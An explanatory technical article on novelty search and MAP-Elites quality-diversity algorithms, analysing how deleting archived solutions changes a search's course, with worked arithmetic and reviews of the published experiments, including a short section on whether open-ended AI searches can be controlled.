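# Keeping and deleting solutions in novelty search and quality-diversity archives as a way to steer the search

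## Searching without a fixed objective, and what an archive stores

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms are types of evolutionary search, a computer method that finds designs by copying earlier ones with small changes and testing the results. Engineers use it when they can measure how good a design is but have no formula for improving it. It has produced antennas that NASA flew in space, patentable electronic circuits and controllers for walking robots. Most evolutionary algorithms pursue a single measured goal. Novelty search has no such goal and rewards designs for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity algorithms collect many kinds of design and look for a good example of each.

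Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms both keep an archive, a set of past designs that the algorithm consults as it runs. Because these designs influence which ones the algorithm produces next, a developer who dislikes where a search is heading might try to redirect it by deleting some of them. The effect of a deletion depends on how the algorithm uses its archive.

### Solutions, mutation and descent

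A solution is a candidate that the search has produced, such as a robot controller or a program. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the first detailed account of the quality-diversity algorithm MAP-Elites, explain the process in terms borrowed from biology. Each solution has a genome, the description from which the computer builds it (for a neural network, this might be a list of connection strengths). The algorithm copies a genome and changes the copy at random (mutation), or combines parts of two genomes (crossover). It then runs the new solution, often in simulation, and scores its performance. This score is called fitness. Selection is the choice of which solutions become parents, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm favours those with high fitness. A lineage is a solution and its descendants.

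Many recent systems replace random mutation with a language model that reads the parent program and writes an edited version of it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as general-purpose mutation operators, and adds that the same models can be used to judge which results are worth exploring further.

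### Why anyone would ignore the goal

Evolutionary search usually breeds from the highest-scoring solutions, which fails on problems that researchers call deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a simple one. A simulated robot has a fixed time to drive through a maze, and its fitness is higher the closer it finishes to the exit. The maze contains dead ends that run close to the exit. A robot that drives into one of them scores better than a robot that starts along the true route, which at first leads away from the exit. Selection therefore favours the robot in the dead end, its offspring end up there too, and the search stalls.

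The robot on the true route is a stepping stone, meaning a solution that later turns out to be an ancestor of something valuable, whatever its own quality. A solution can be called a stepping stone only in hindsight. When the robot first appears, its score doesn't show that it matters, so a search that discards low-scoring solutions discards it too.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to stop measuring progress. They summarised each robot by the place where it came to rest. This summary is a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that record what a solution does. The set of all possible descriptors is the behaviour space. Their algorithm rewarded a robot for stopping far from where other robots had stopped. Crashing near the start soon becomes common, so robots can keep earning reward only by getting somewhere else, and some eventually reach the exit.

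On the harder of the two mazes, fitness-based search found the exit in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. A control that assigned fitness at random found it in 4, so measuring progress gave no benefit there. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded in every run, but fitness-based search needed about three times as many trials.

Rewarding novelty works when the environment limits which new behaviours are possible, so it does not help on every problem. When Lehman and Stanley opened two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference too small to be meaningful. A robot that leaves the maze can always stop somewhere new in the open space outside without learning anything about mazes.

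### A memory and a breeding pool

An algorithm that rewards novelty needs a record of earlier solutions. Lehman and Stanley's version compares each new solution with the current population and with an archive of past solutions that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest of these solutions. An archived solution therefore makes its own neighbourhood in behaviour space less rewarding, but it produces no offspring because parents come from the population. Cully and Demiris (2017), who fit both kinds of algorithm into one framework in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, point out that the novelty archive is independent of the breeding population.

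MAP-Elites divides behaviour space into cells and keeps an archive of the best solution found so far in each cell (its elite). It draws every new parent from this archive, so a solution that leaves it has no more offspring.

Deletion therefore affects novelty search and MAP-Elites differently. Suppose a developer wants maze robots to stop visiting one corner and deletes every archived solution that ended there. In novelty search, this removes the record of earlier visits. Unless robots in the current population still end there, the next one to reach the corner gets a higher novelty score than it would have before the deletion, and any parents in the population that were heading that way continue to reproduce. In MAP-Elites, the same deletion removes parents whose offspring would probably have ended nearby, so visits to the corner should become rarer at first. But it also empties the corner's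 cells, and an empty cell accepts any solution, however low its fitness. These effects follow from the rules of the two algorithms, but only an experiment can establish how strong they are and how long they last.

Cully and Demiris suggest keeping two archives at once, one that accumulates solutions to drive exploration and another that holds the collection the user will receive. Deleting solutions only from the second would clean up the output without affecting the search.

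When a language model generates new programs, an archived program can influence offspring that do not descend from it. The system in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) gives its model a parent program to work from and two contrasting programs from elsewhere in the archive as inspiration. A developer who traced a lineage through parent links alone would miss the influence of those two programs.

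### What a developer can still change

A developer who dislikes the results of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm can rewrite the fitness function. Abandoning the objective removes that option. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which proposed a standard framework for comparing quality-diversity algorithms, notes that the turn to novelty gives up the ability to specify in advance what is good and what is bad. Quality-diversity algorithms restore a measure of quality, but they apply it within each region of behaviour space and treat all regions as equally important, so the standard version has no way to mark a region as unwanted. The developer can still change the behaviour descriptor, the source of variation, the choice of parents, and the retention rule, which decides which solutions enter the archive, stay in it and leave.

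The descriptor determines which differences between solutions the archive can record. Its coarseness matters less than whether it distinguishes stepping stones from dead ends. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its fitness instead of its position, two robots at opposite ends of the maze looked identical if they were equally far from the exit, and success on the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. Making the position coarser did far less damage. With a four-by-four grid laid over the maze, which left only sixteen distinguishable behaviours, novelty search took about three times as long but still solved it.

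Deleting solutions cell by cell can target only the properties that define the archive's cells. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searches for better rules for managing a language model's cache, using OpenEvolve, an open-source engine in which a language model rewrites code. Its archive sorts programs by the length of their source code and by how far apart they lie in a numerical representation of code. Neither axis measures what a program does when it runs, so deleting programs cell by cell cannot single out a bad behaviour.

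Variation determines which new solutions a search can reach from existing ones. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a language model to make low-, medium- or high-strength edits on request. Across 252 searches, they found that this training made the size of behavioural changes easier to control and the searches more efficient. A developer could use this control to keep offspring close to known solutions, but the search would then discover less.

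Variation operators can also have biases that nobody chose. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small gridworld programs in chains of 300 successive mutations, accepting every valid result so that selection played no part. They reduced each program to its skeleton, the control structure without the particular actions and directions. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of mutations produced a skeleton that the chain had already visited. A classical operator that swaps random branches of the program showed no comparable convergence. The experiment had no archive and examined only the form of the code, not its behaviour. Still, it gives a reason for caution about using deletion to steer the search. If the model that writes the offspring is biased towards certain forms, deleting an example of one from the archive does not remove the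 bias.

The basic form of MAP-Elites chooses parents from the elites with equal probability. Cully and Demiris observe that this weakens selection as the collection grows, since each member's chance of being chosen shrinks. The OpenEvolve runs instead weighted fitness at 0.7 and recency at 0.3, so old, mediocre programs are chosen as parents less often without being deleted.

Cully and Demiris proposed a curiosity score, in which a parent gains a point each time one of its offspring enters the archive and loses half a point each time one fails to. This score would work badly with deletion, because an emptied cell accepts whatever arrives, so the parents whose offspring refill it would gain points and breed more often. Cully and Demiris did not test this case, but it follows from their scoring rule.

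Retention rules vary just as widely. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs* describes an archive that admits every valid program, whatever its fitness, to support later variety. In the largest OpenEvolve run, only about 12% of the language model's outputs passed the tests and entered the archive. However, the first system picks parents at random with odds weighted towards fitness, so a weak program can stay in the archive for a whole run and rarely be chosen.

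### Control and creativity

Researchers disagree about whether these adjustments amount to control, and the disagreement covers a wider class of systems than archives. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended to an observer if its products stay novel and learnable. The products are novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given date, less predictable products will follow. To be learnable, they must also let the observer predict better from a longer record of past products.

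Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Position*, which argues that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They conclude that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity", for two reasons. First, such systems typically run without fixed objectives or constraints, so their designers have little basis for guiding them. Second, the system and its surroundings change as it runs, so guidance that worked early on may stop working and needs continual revision.

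The first reason fits novelty search better than it fits MAP-Elites, where the developer picks a measure of quality and the dimensions of the map. A MAP-Elites run with a fixed grid is also not clearly open-ended under the definition, because it has a finite number of cells, and once they are full, anything new has to be new in a way the descriptor does not capture. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because a developer writes a deletion rule with current solutions in mind and then applies it to descendants that do not exist yet.

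Sheth and colleagues make an argument here but do not measure how much control a system loses for a given gain in creativity. They do not treat control as hopeless, and their suggested safeguards include having people filter which products the system carries into its next round. In an archive, that filter would be a retention rule. They also consider the sceptical view that open-ended systems may be too hard to constrain for any safeguard to work. They reply that finding risks early preserves the benefits and prevents overregulation. That may be true, but it does not address whether safeguards are feasible.

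Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had earlier asked whether and how anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They saw reasons for doubt, because small changes at the start affect a long chain of later events and the designer has only indirect influence, more like an economy's regulator than a product designer. But they also thought such searches might have higher-level regularities that a designer could learn to predict and exploit.

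Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads people released in Australia wrecked ecosystems and left the original problem unsolved. The fox breeders chose the parents in every generation by a trait they could observe, whereas the people who released the toads intervened in an ecosystem and then left it to run. A single deletion in the middle of a search looks more like releasing the toads, though the analogy is loose.

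Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations" and proposed experiments. One would vary the conditions of a search widely to find which ones reliably change its outcome. Another would test whether a search can fill wanted niches without ever finding good solutions for unwanted ones. A third would stop a run partway, continue it as several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart. That drift is the baseline for any claim about steering, because a deletion has steered a run only if it changes the run's course more than a new seed would.

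*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of self-improving agents that discusses both papers, begins some of this work by comparing the same archive under different eligibility rules. It reports that agents can start reusing something invalid without any attacker planting it, and that selection then determines whether the failure stays active. Because only the rules change and the archive stays the same, the comparison is more directly relevant to the choice of parents than to deletion.

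## Novelty search: how remembered behaviours push the search away

Novelty search does not select parents from its archive, so deleting an entry changes only how the algorithm scores later solutions. How much the scores change depends on how many neighbours the algorithm counts, and how long the change lasts depends on how soon other solutions occupy the same region of behaviour space.

### The algorithm step by step

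Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, use a deliberately simple version of the algorithm. It starts with a random population and an empty archive, then repeats these steps every generation:

1. Mutate members of the population to produce offspring.
2. Test each solution and note its behaviour descriptor.
3. Pool the population, the offspring and the archive into one reference set.
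4. Score each member of the population and each offspring for novelty against the reference set.
5. Copy a few offspring into the archive.
6. Keep the most novel solutions among the population and offspring as the next population.

In their maze experiments, the population held 100 solutions, each generation added 200 offspring, and a run lasted 1,000 generations.

Written out for the k nearest neighbours in the reference set, the novelty score of a solution x is:

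$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The developer chooses k and the distance measure, which is usually the straight-line distance between two descriptors. Most later studies set k to 15, as Lehman and Stanley (2008) did when they introduced the algorithm in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*.

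The algorithm recalculates these scores every generation, so an unchanged solution can lose its place because its own offspring behave similarly.

### The arithmetic of a deletion

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, k is 2, and the archive holds solutions at 1, 3, 4.8, 5.1, 7 and 9, ignoring the population for now. A new solution at 5 has its nearest neighbours at 5.1 and 4.8, which are 0.1 and 0.2 away, so its novelty score is the mean of those distances, 0.15. No position between 1 and 9 scores lower.

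If the developer now deletes the entries at 4.8 and 5.1, the newcomer's nearest neighbours are 3 and 7, each 2 away, and its score rises to 2. Before the deletion, the best score anywhere between 1 and 9 was 1, so the developer has turned the lowest-scoring spot in the explored range into the highest-scoring one. Deleting only the entry at 5.1 has a similar effect, raising the newcomer's score to 1.1.

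The attraction weakens as the search returns to the region. If the newcomer at 5 enters the archive, the next arrival, at 5.1, scores 1. Once that is added too, a solution between them scores 0.05. Two recorded visits have undone the deletion. In general, a region stays attractive until the archive holds about k solutions from it.

Members of the population count among the k nearest neighbours even if they never enter the archive, so deleting an archive entry has little effect on scores until the population leaves the region. A larger k also reduces the effect of small deletions. With k at 15, removing three entries from a cluster of a hundred changes the scores there very little, since other members of the cluster replace them as nearest neighbours.

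These figures describe an incentive, which can affect the search only if some current parent can produce offspring in the region.

### Which solutions enter the archive

The admission rule determines which visited behaviours stay in the archive. Lehman and Stanley admitted any solution whose novelty score exceeded a moving threshold, which began at 3. If 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, the algorithm lowered the threshold by 5%, and if more than four solutions entered in that time, it raised the threshold by 20%. Each solution also had a 0.1% chance of entering whatever its score. Random admission therefore added two or three solutions per 2,500 evaluations on average, while the threshold adjustments were meant to keep additions to four or fewer. Random admission may thus have supplied a large part of an archive that researchers usually describe as novelty-based.

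Later versions use simpler rules, either adding a fixed number of the most novel solutions in each generation or adding solutions at random. The argument for adding them at random is that recording only highly novel solutions can penalise areas that deserve more exploration. The first solution to reach a promising area is very likely to enter the archive, where it lowers the novelty scores of the next solutions to arrive there.

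Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared these choices in six simulated mazes. The share of space irrelevant to the route ranged from about 30% in one maze to 99.5% in another, which had no outer boundary. They combined three kinds of archive (none, the most novel few, a random few) with six values of k from 1 to 199, and ran each combination 30 times in each maze, or 180 times in total. The population was 200 and the archives had no size limit. They counted how often runs solved the maze and measured how evenly all the solutions from a run were spread over 100 equal regions of it.

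Random admission explored more evenly than novelty-based admission at every value of k, achieved the highest success rates and was less sensitive to the choice of k. Doncieux and colleagues instead measured how widely and evenly the offspring of the current population could spread, and found that both rules did about equally well. However, solutions survived longer under random admission and landed closer to their parents. Doncieux and colleagues expected this, because a random rule usually leaves the most novel solution in a generation out of the archive, so that solution keeps its high novelty score for longer.

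The same delay would matter after a deletion. Under either novelty-based rule, the first solution to land in the emptied region has an unusually high score, so it is likely to enter the archive and start filling the gap at once. Under random admission, with six entries drawn from 200 solutions per generation as in the mazes, each solution that lands there has a 3% chance of entering the archive, so it would take about 33 visits to regain one entry. The region could therefore stay attractive for longer under random admission, the rule that explores more evenly, although visitors lower the region's score while they remain in the population. This prediction follows from the rules, and neither group tested it.

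### How large the archive needs to be

An archive that grows without limit slows the search, because the algorithm must check more and more entries to find each solution's neighbours. In their later work on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley tried a limit of 250 entries, with each new entry overwriting the oldest once the archive was full. All 40 runs solved the maze, taking 38,324 evaluations on average, which was not significantly more than the 35,109 needed without the limit. Lehman and Stanley recognised that overwriting entries might send the search back to places no longer recorded in the archive, but suggested that the current population might no longer be able to reach them.

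A simpler explanation may be that many runs finished before the archive was full, so the algorithm never overwrote anything in them. This would be the case if the runs used the 2008 admission settings, under which an archive would hold roughly a hundred entries after 38,000 evaluations.

Gomes and colleagues also found that archive size hardly matters. Varying the number of solutions added per generation from 2 to 14 had no significant effect on success and a negligible one on evenness. Even removing the archive did little harm if k was small. With no archive and k = 5, the success rate did not differ significantly from that of the best novelty-based archive (p = 0.91) or the best random one (p = 0.09). The second comparison is weaker evidence of equality, since a p-value of 0.09 is compatible with a modest advantage that 180 runs could not confirm. Gomes and colleagues also pooled the six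 mazes in these comparisons, so the average could hide a maze in which the archive mattered a great deal.

Without an archive, scoring each solution against the entire population, with k at 199, did significantly worse than every other treatment. This is probably because the average distance to all other solutions is highest at the edges of the population's range. Such a score rewards extremes and gives little extra credit to solutions that fill a gap in the middle.

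Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, reached a very different result with an artificial problem in which all reachable behaviours lie on a flat spiral with 15 turns. The curve is about 44 units long but fits inside a circle of radius less than 1, and neighbouring turns are only about 0.06 apart. Two features of the problem push the search outwards. First, solutions on neighbouring turns are close in straight-line distance, even though a search that moves along the curve must go all the way round to get from one to the other, and this lowers the novelty scores near the centre. Second, the genome is an angle, and the same change of angle covers more of the curve on an outer turn than on an inner one.

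With a population of 30, k = 10 and no archive, the search got stuck near the outer edge of the spiral. It covered the whole spiral only when Salehi and colleagues removed both biases, by measuring distance along the curve and by changing the genome so that mutations moved solutions equally far in either direction.

They then restored both biases and added an archive that admitted and removed entries at random. The search covered the spiral with an unlimited archive, but not with archives of 50, 100 or 200 entries. Consistent success within a single run of 1,000 generations required more than 1,000 entries.

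To see why, Salehi and colleagues recorded how far, and in which direction, mutation had moved the surviving solutions along the curve in each generation. With an unlimited archive, the population moved outwards for many generations, then inwards for many more, then outwards again, with smaller and smaller swings. During each outward phase, the archive gained entries on the outer turns, which lowered the scores there until the less crowded inner turns scored higher. An archive of 200 was too small to drive the population all the way back.

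A small archive with random removal soon loses its records of the centre, but this does not encourage the search to return there. Random removal thins the records everywhere, including in the outer turns, so these never become crowded enough to push the population inwards. A novelty score sends the search towards places with fewer records than their surroundings, and removing entries at the same rate everywhere does not create such places. Targeted deletion creates one by emptying a single region and leaving the dense records around it intact. A large archive may therefore strengthen the pull of a deleted region, because it pushes the search strongly away from everywhere else.

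### Why the mazes and the spiral disagree

Gomes and colleagues varied how fast an archive grew but never removed an entry, so even their slowest-growing archive kept its early records permanently. Salehi and colleagues capped the archive's size and discarded entries at random. Their test was also harder, because a spiral run succeeds only if it covers everything, while a maze run succeeds once one robot reaches the exit, even if the run never returns to the areas it skipped.

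Population size probably matters too. In the mazes, the 200 current solutions provided a good deal of short-term memory, and the search without an archive worked best with k between 5 and 15, a small fraction of the population. On the spiral, k was a third of the population. In the mazes, that fraction would give a k of about 67, which is in the range where removing the archive worsened performance. This might partly explain the trouble Salehi and colleagues had without an archive, but it does not explain why 200 entries were still too few.

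The shape of the space is a better explanation for that. A spiral has only one path back to the centre, and its two biases both make the search less likely to take it. Salehi and colleagues caution that a search in more dimensions would usually have many paths between two points. Walls also make straight-line distance misleading in a maze, but less severely than 15 tightly wound turns do. Neither group ran the six mazes with archives limited to 50, 200 and 1,000 entries, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the shape.

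The experiments on limited archives are more relevant to a developer considering deletion than those on growth rates, because only a limited archive loses entries. But Lehman and Stanley removed the oldest entries and Salehi and colleagues removed random ones, so neither group chose entries by their position in behaviour space.

### Avoiding old ground and returning to it

Researchers usually explain the archive as a guard against cycling. Without it, a population might leave one area for another, return once the empty first area counts as novel again, and go back and forth indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley wrote in 2008 that, with the archive, backtracking "is effectively avoided" in behaviour spaces of any dimension.

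Salehi and colleagues call this account inaccurate or at least incomplete. They agree that avoiding recently visited areas helps in the short term, but argue that over a longer period a search often needs to go back, because reaching some areas may depend on a rare mutation that can only happen to a solution in one particular place. The search then has to return to that place many times before the mutation happens. On the spiral, a large archive helped because it sent the population back.

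The two accounts are compatible if they describe different periods. An archive entry always makes its own neighbourhood less attractive, but where the search goes depends on how crowded that neighbourhood is relative to others. Soon after a visit, the area is more crowded than unexplored ones, so the search avoids it. Later, once the other areas have become just as crowded, the search no longer favours them.

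Evidence from more realistic problems supports this. Doncieux and colleagues ran novelty search in a maze, on a simulated two-jointed arm that pushes a ball, and on a simple mathematical problem. All three limit what a solution can reach. The population kept moving after the search reached those limits. Even long after offspring had reached the whole space, surviving solutions were young and far from their parents. Any large move at that stage takes the search back to somewhere it has been, although age and distance from the parent do not show directly which areas it revisited.

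Doncieux and colleagues also tried a variant that discouraged the search from returning to explored areas. It scored each solution by its distance from the convex hull of all earlier descriptors (the smallest shape without dents that contains them), and solutions inside the hull received negative scores. The search went to the boundary and stayed there. Turnover collapsed, and the population lost much of its evolvability, meaning how much of behaviour space its offspring could reach and how evenly they covered it. Preventing a search from returning to explored areas can therefore damage its ability to find anything new. Forbidding a single small region would presumably do less damage than forbidding the entire interior, but they did not test that.

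In a further experiment, they ran novelty search normally, saved its reference set and replaced the population with random solutions. In some runs the algorithm then scored solutions against the saved set without updating it, and in the others it updated the set as usual. Evolvability dropped after the restart in both cases, but recovered quickly only where the reference set kept changing. If the set is frozen, a gap in it keeps the same novelty score however many solutions arrive there, so the population can settle in it. In the worked example, if the archive were frozen straight after the deletion and solutions were scored against the archive alone, position 5 would keep a score of 2 for the rest of the run.

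An untouched archive does not keep novelty search out of an unwanted region permanently, because the search may return once it has explored everything else about as thoroughly. An experiment on deletion would therefore need the baseline that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, unaltered copies of a run, to show how often the search returns without deletion.

### Measuring when old areas become novel again

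Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, devised two measures of cycling that would suit such an experiment. Both use Q(i, j), the average novelty that the population of generation i would have if it were evaluated at generation j. The first measure is the ratio Q(i, j)/Q(i, i), averaged over all later generations j. It should be below 1 in a search that keeps track of where it has been, because old populations should look less novel as time passes. The second measure finds the generation at which the old population looked least novel and counts the later generations in which its novelty exceeds that minimum by more than a small margin. It can reveal a late rise that the average hides.

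They applied both measures to a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a large maze. The descriptor was 16 positions along the ant's path, or 32 numbers, and the algorithm rewarded visits to three marked areas as well as novelty. The archive gained ten entries per generation, up to a limit of 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000. The average ratio stayed below 1 at all three limits. However, old populations became less novel and then more novel again, and in one example with the 4,000-entry archive they eventually looked more novel than when they first appeared. Larger archives reduced the effect.

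This is the closest published measurement to the worked example, because it shows scores in old areas rising under a limited archive. However, it comes from only three runs per setting, and it shows a change in the incentive rather than an actual return to those areas. The effect did not harm the task, since every version solved it within the first hundred generations, when the smallest archive was about half full and had not yet discarded anything.

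Salehi and colleagues' alternative, called BR-NS for behaviour recognition-based novelty search, has no archive. It uses two neural networks that take a behaviour descriptor as input. The first has random connection strengths that never change, so it gives each descriptor an arbitrary but fixed output. The algorithm trains the second network to reproduce the first one's output for the behaviours that the search produces. The novelty of a behaviour is the squared difference between the two outputs. This difference is small if the search has produced similar behaviours before, because the second network has been trained on them, and large if the behaviour is unfamiliar.

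Over 20 runs in a deceptive maze, BR-NS eventually covered the whole space but took slightly longer than a search with an archive of up to 10,000 entries. Neither showed any cycling. On the ant task, BR-NS scored lower than all three archives on both measures of cycling. It also computed novelty about four times as fast as the archive of 6,000, though that archive achieved slightly better coverage.

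A developer can't delete individual entries from BR-NS's record of past behaviour, because that record is spread across the second network's connections. The network can still lose parts of the record, however. The algorithm trains it only on the latest generation's behaviours and then discards that data, and neural networks trained on a changing stream of examples are prone to losing what they learned earlier. Salehi and colleagues raised this problem in 2022 when they considered using a similar measure alongside an archive. A search of this kind might return to an old region because the network's record of it has faded, and the stored data wouldn't show a developer when that happened.

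### How gaps in the archive fill

Research on how archives grow helps to predict what happens to the gap left by a deletion. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) argues that novelty search works towards a well-spaced archive, disputing the common claim that it has no objective and simply diverges. He describes the ideal archive as an ε-net, a concept from geometry. Every location in the space is within a distance ε of some member of the net, which rules out large gaps, and no two members are closer together than ε, which prevents wasteful crowding.

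Wiegand tested simplified algorithms in a five-dimensional space with no boundaries, where an archive could keep spreading out forever. A solution entered the archive if its average distance to its three nearest neighbours there exceeded 0.45. He ran 50 trials of each version for 500 generations. In versions with a separate population, the archive kept growing, but new entries eventually stopped improving its coverage and only filled areas it already surrounded. This happened within 500 generations at all seven population sizes he tried. It had not happened by then in a version that drew its parents from the archive, and he extrapolated that this version would take longer than any of the others.

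The comparison has several limitations. Wiegand measured distances between genomes, not between behaviours. His population version chose parents by comparing offspring only with each other, so the archive did not influence which solutions bred, unlike in ordinary novelty search. He also estimated how tightly the archive was packed from the largest distance between two entries, although the definition depends on the smallest. The results support the claim that an archive can keep growing without reaching new territory, but the timings may not apply to ordinary novelty search.

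Still, the idea of a well-spaced archive helps explain what a threshold does after a deletion. If a solution in the worked example must score more than 1.5 to enter, no position between 1 and 9 qualifies before the deletion, because the highest score there is 1. After the deletion, only the positions between 3.5 and 6.5 in that range qualify. The threshold therefore admits new entries only from the part of the explored range that the developer wanted to get rid of.

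Whether new points fill the gap depends on where their parents are. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, grew archives of 3,000 points on an unbounded plane, admitting a new point only if it lay more than 0.5 from every existing one. When they drew parents from the whole archive, growth kept slowing, because most parents lay in the interior and their offspring landed too close to existing points. Drawing parents only from the most recent entries, which lie mostly near the outer edge, made growth much faster. But restricting the choice too far left gaps in the archive's interior that the search had moved past.

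A gap left by deletion could persist in the same way if the population has moved far from it, as Lehman and Stanley suggested of the entries they overwrote. This is more likely in a large or unbounded space. In the bounded problems Doncieux and colleagues studied, the population as a whole could produce offspring almost anywhere within reach, so a gap would probably soon fill.

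## MAP-Elites: one survivor per cell, and what an emptied cell does

Deleting a solution from a MAP-Elites archive removes a possible parent and also removes the quality that later solutions in its cell would have to beat. How much either effect matters depends largely on the grid, which the developer normally fixes before the search begins.

### The loop

MAP-Elites starts by sorting a batch of random solutions into an empty grid. It then repeats four steps until it has used up its evaluations:

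1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Copy the parent's genome and change the copy by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Run the offspring and record its quality and behaviour descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, or the offspring is better than the cell's elite, store the offspring there. Otherwise discard it.

An offspring enters the archive "if and only if" it meets one of the two conditions in the last step (Faldor and Flageat, 2023, *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*). Its age and what its descendants might become do not affect whether it enters. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) says that the empty-cell condition makes the search explore and the quality condition makes it improve the solutions it has.

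Versions of MAP-Elites differ on whether a new solution can replace a cell's occupant when the two are equally good. Mouret and Clune's pseudocode requires the new solution to be strictly better, although the comment beside it also allows a tie. The version in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) accepts any solution that is "no worse". If a tie is enough, the occupant can change many times without any gain in quality, so a developer who marks an elite for deletion may later find a different solution in its cell.

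Mouret and Clune argue that MAP-Elites avoids the cycling that can be a problem in novelty search, because it has only an archive and no separate population that could move back and forth. This seems right for an unaltered run on a fixed grid, where a filled cell stays filled and its recorded quality never falls. Deleting a solution empties its cell, and a worse solution can then fill it.

### The grid as a retention rule

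The grid's axes determine which differences between solutions the archive protects. Mouret and Clune showed this with simulated soft robots made of cubes of muscle, soft tissue or a stiff material like bone. A robot's quality was the distance it covered in ten seconds. In earlier work, ordinary evolution had rarely used bone, even after researchers tried many settings and environments to encourage it. Mouret and Clune made the percentage of bone one axis and the robot's size the other. The grid then held designs ranging from a fast, flexible biped to a slow one with a heavy shell.

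Bone generally slows these robots down, so a bony robot would lose if all the robots competed on speed. It survives on the map because it competes only with robots of similar size and bone content. By the same rule, two robots with equal size and bone content but quite different gaits compete for one place, and the archive discards the slower one.

Some axes hide differences that a developer might care about. *DEI* (2026), which searches for programs that fight each other in the game Core War, multiplies a program's code length by its average lifespan to get one of its two axes. A long program that dies early can have the same value on that axis as a short program that survives. If the other axis does not separate them, the archive keeps only the better fighter.

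The grid's resolution limits how many solutions can survive. The number of cells is the product of the interval counts on all the axes, so it grows very quickly as a developer adds axes. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) gives figures for a maze robot. When the descriptor is the robot's end point, a grid with 71 intervals on each of the two axes has 5,041 cells. When the descriptor is ten points along the robot's path, the grid has 20 axes, and only two intervals on each produce 1,048,576 cells.

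The end-point grid keeps only one controller for each finishing area, so it cannot hold two routes to the same place. To test the effect of this limit, Vassiliades and colleagues ran the archived controllers in 16 altered mazes, each with a single open route to the goal. The end-point archives still typically contained a controller that got within a robot's radius of the goal in every maze. Discarding alternative routes did little harm here, perhaps because the robots had sensors and could react to a blocked opening.

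A poor choice of resolution also wastes evaluations. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes that a fixed grid can use them on irrelevant distinctions while undersampling the variation that matters. In Mouret and Clune's soft robot experiments, MAP-Elites spread its evaluations widely and filled far more of the map than two ordinary evolutionary algorithms, but as a result the solutions in its filled cells were further from the best that any run had found for those cells. Mouret and Clune suspected that longer runs would close the gap.

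In those experiments the grid became finer during the run, from 64 × 64 cells to 128 × 128. When a cell splits into four, its one elite can occupy only one of the new cells. The other three start empty, so each accepts the first solution that lands in it, whatever its fitness. Refining the grid therefore creates empty cells across the map but, unlike deletion, removes no parents.

### What an emptied cell does

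Suppose a cell holds an elite of quality 0.9 and an offspring of quality 0.2 lands there. The algorithm discards the offspring. But if the developer has already deleted the elite, the offspring becomes the cell's new elite, and the next arrival has to beat 0.2 instead of 0.9 to replace it. The new elite is also as likely to be a parent as any other, because the basic algorithm ignores quality when choosing parents.

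Offspring from anywhere on the map can enter an emptied cell more easily. A mediocre solution from an unrelated lineage, which would have lost to the old elite, can now occupy the cell and reproduce.

The lower bar also increases turnover. Suppose ten offspring arrive with qualities spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. In the emptied cell, the nth arrival has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the cell admits 2.9 of the ten on average, compared with 0.8 if its elite were still in place. Each admission gives another genome a chance to breed, even if the next improvement soon replaces it. After the ten arrivals, the emptied cell has a 65% chance of holding something better than the deleted solution. The even spread is optimistic, since offspring in a mature archive are often much worse than the elites, but turnover would also rise under less optimistic assumptions.

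Mouret and Clune's map of soft robots contained a narrow strip of unusually fast robots, all one cube thick, where only about 7% of the available space was filled. Mouret and Clune attributed their speed to a quirk of the simulator. A developer who wanted buildable robots might delete the whole strip, but the simulator would still reward thin sheets, and the next one the search produced would enter the archive because its cell was empty.

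The operator that produces offspring can have the same effect. Faldor and Flageat consider a robot whose quality is higher the less energy it uses and whose descriptor is its final position. The best possible robot stands still, so an operator that changes genomes in the direction expected to raise quality pushes offspring towards standing still, wherever their parents finished. The offspring collect in one cell, and the archive discards most of them because that cell's elite is already good. If a developer deleted that elite, the operator would soon produce a replacement.

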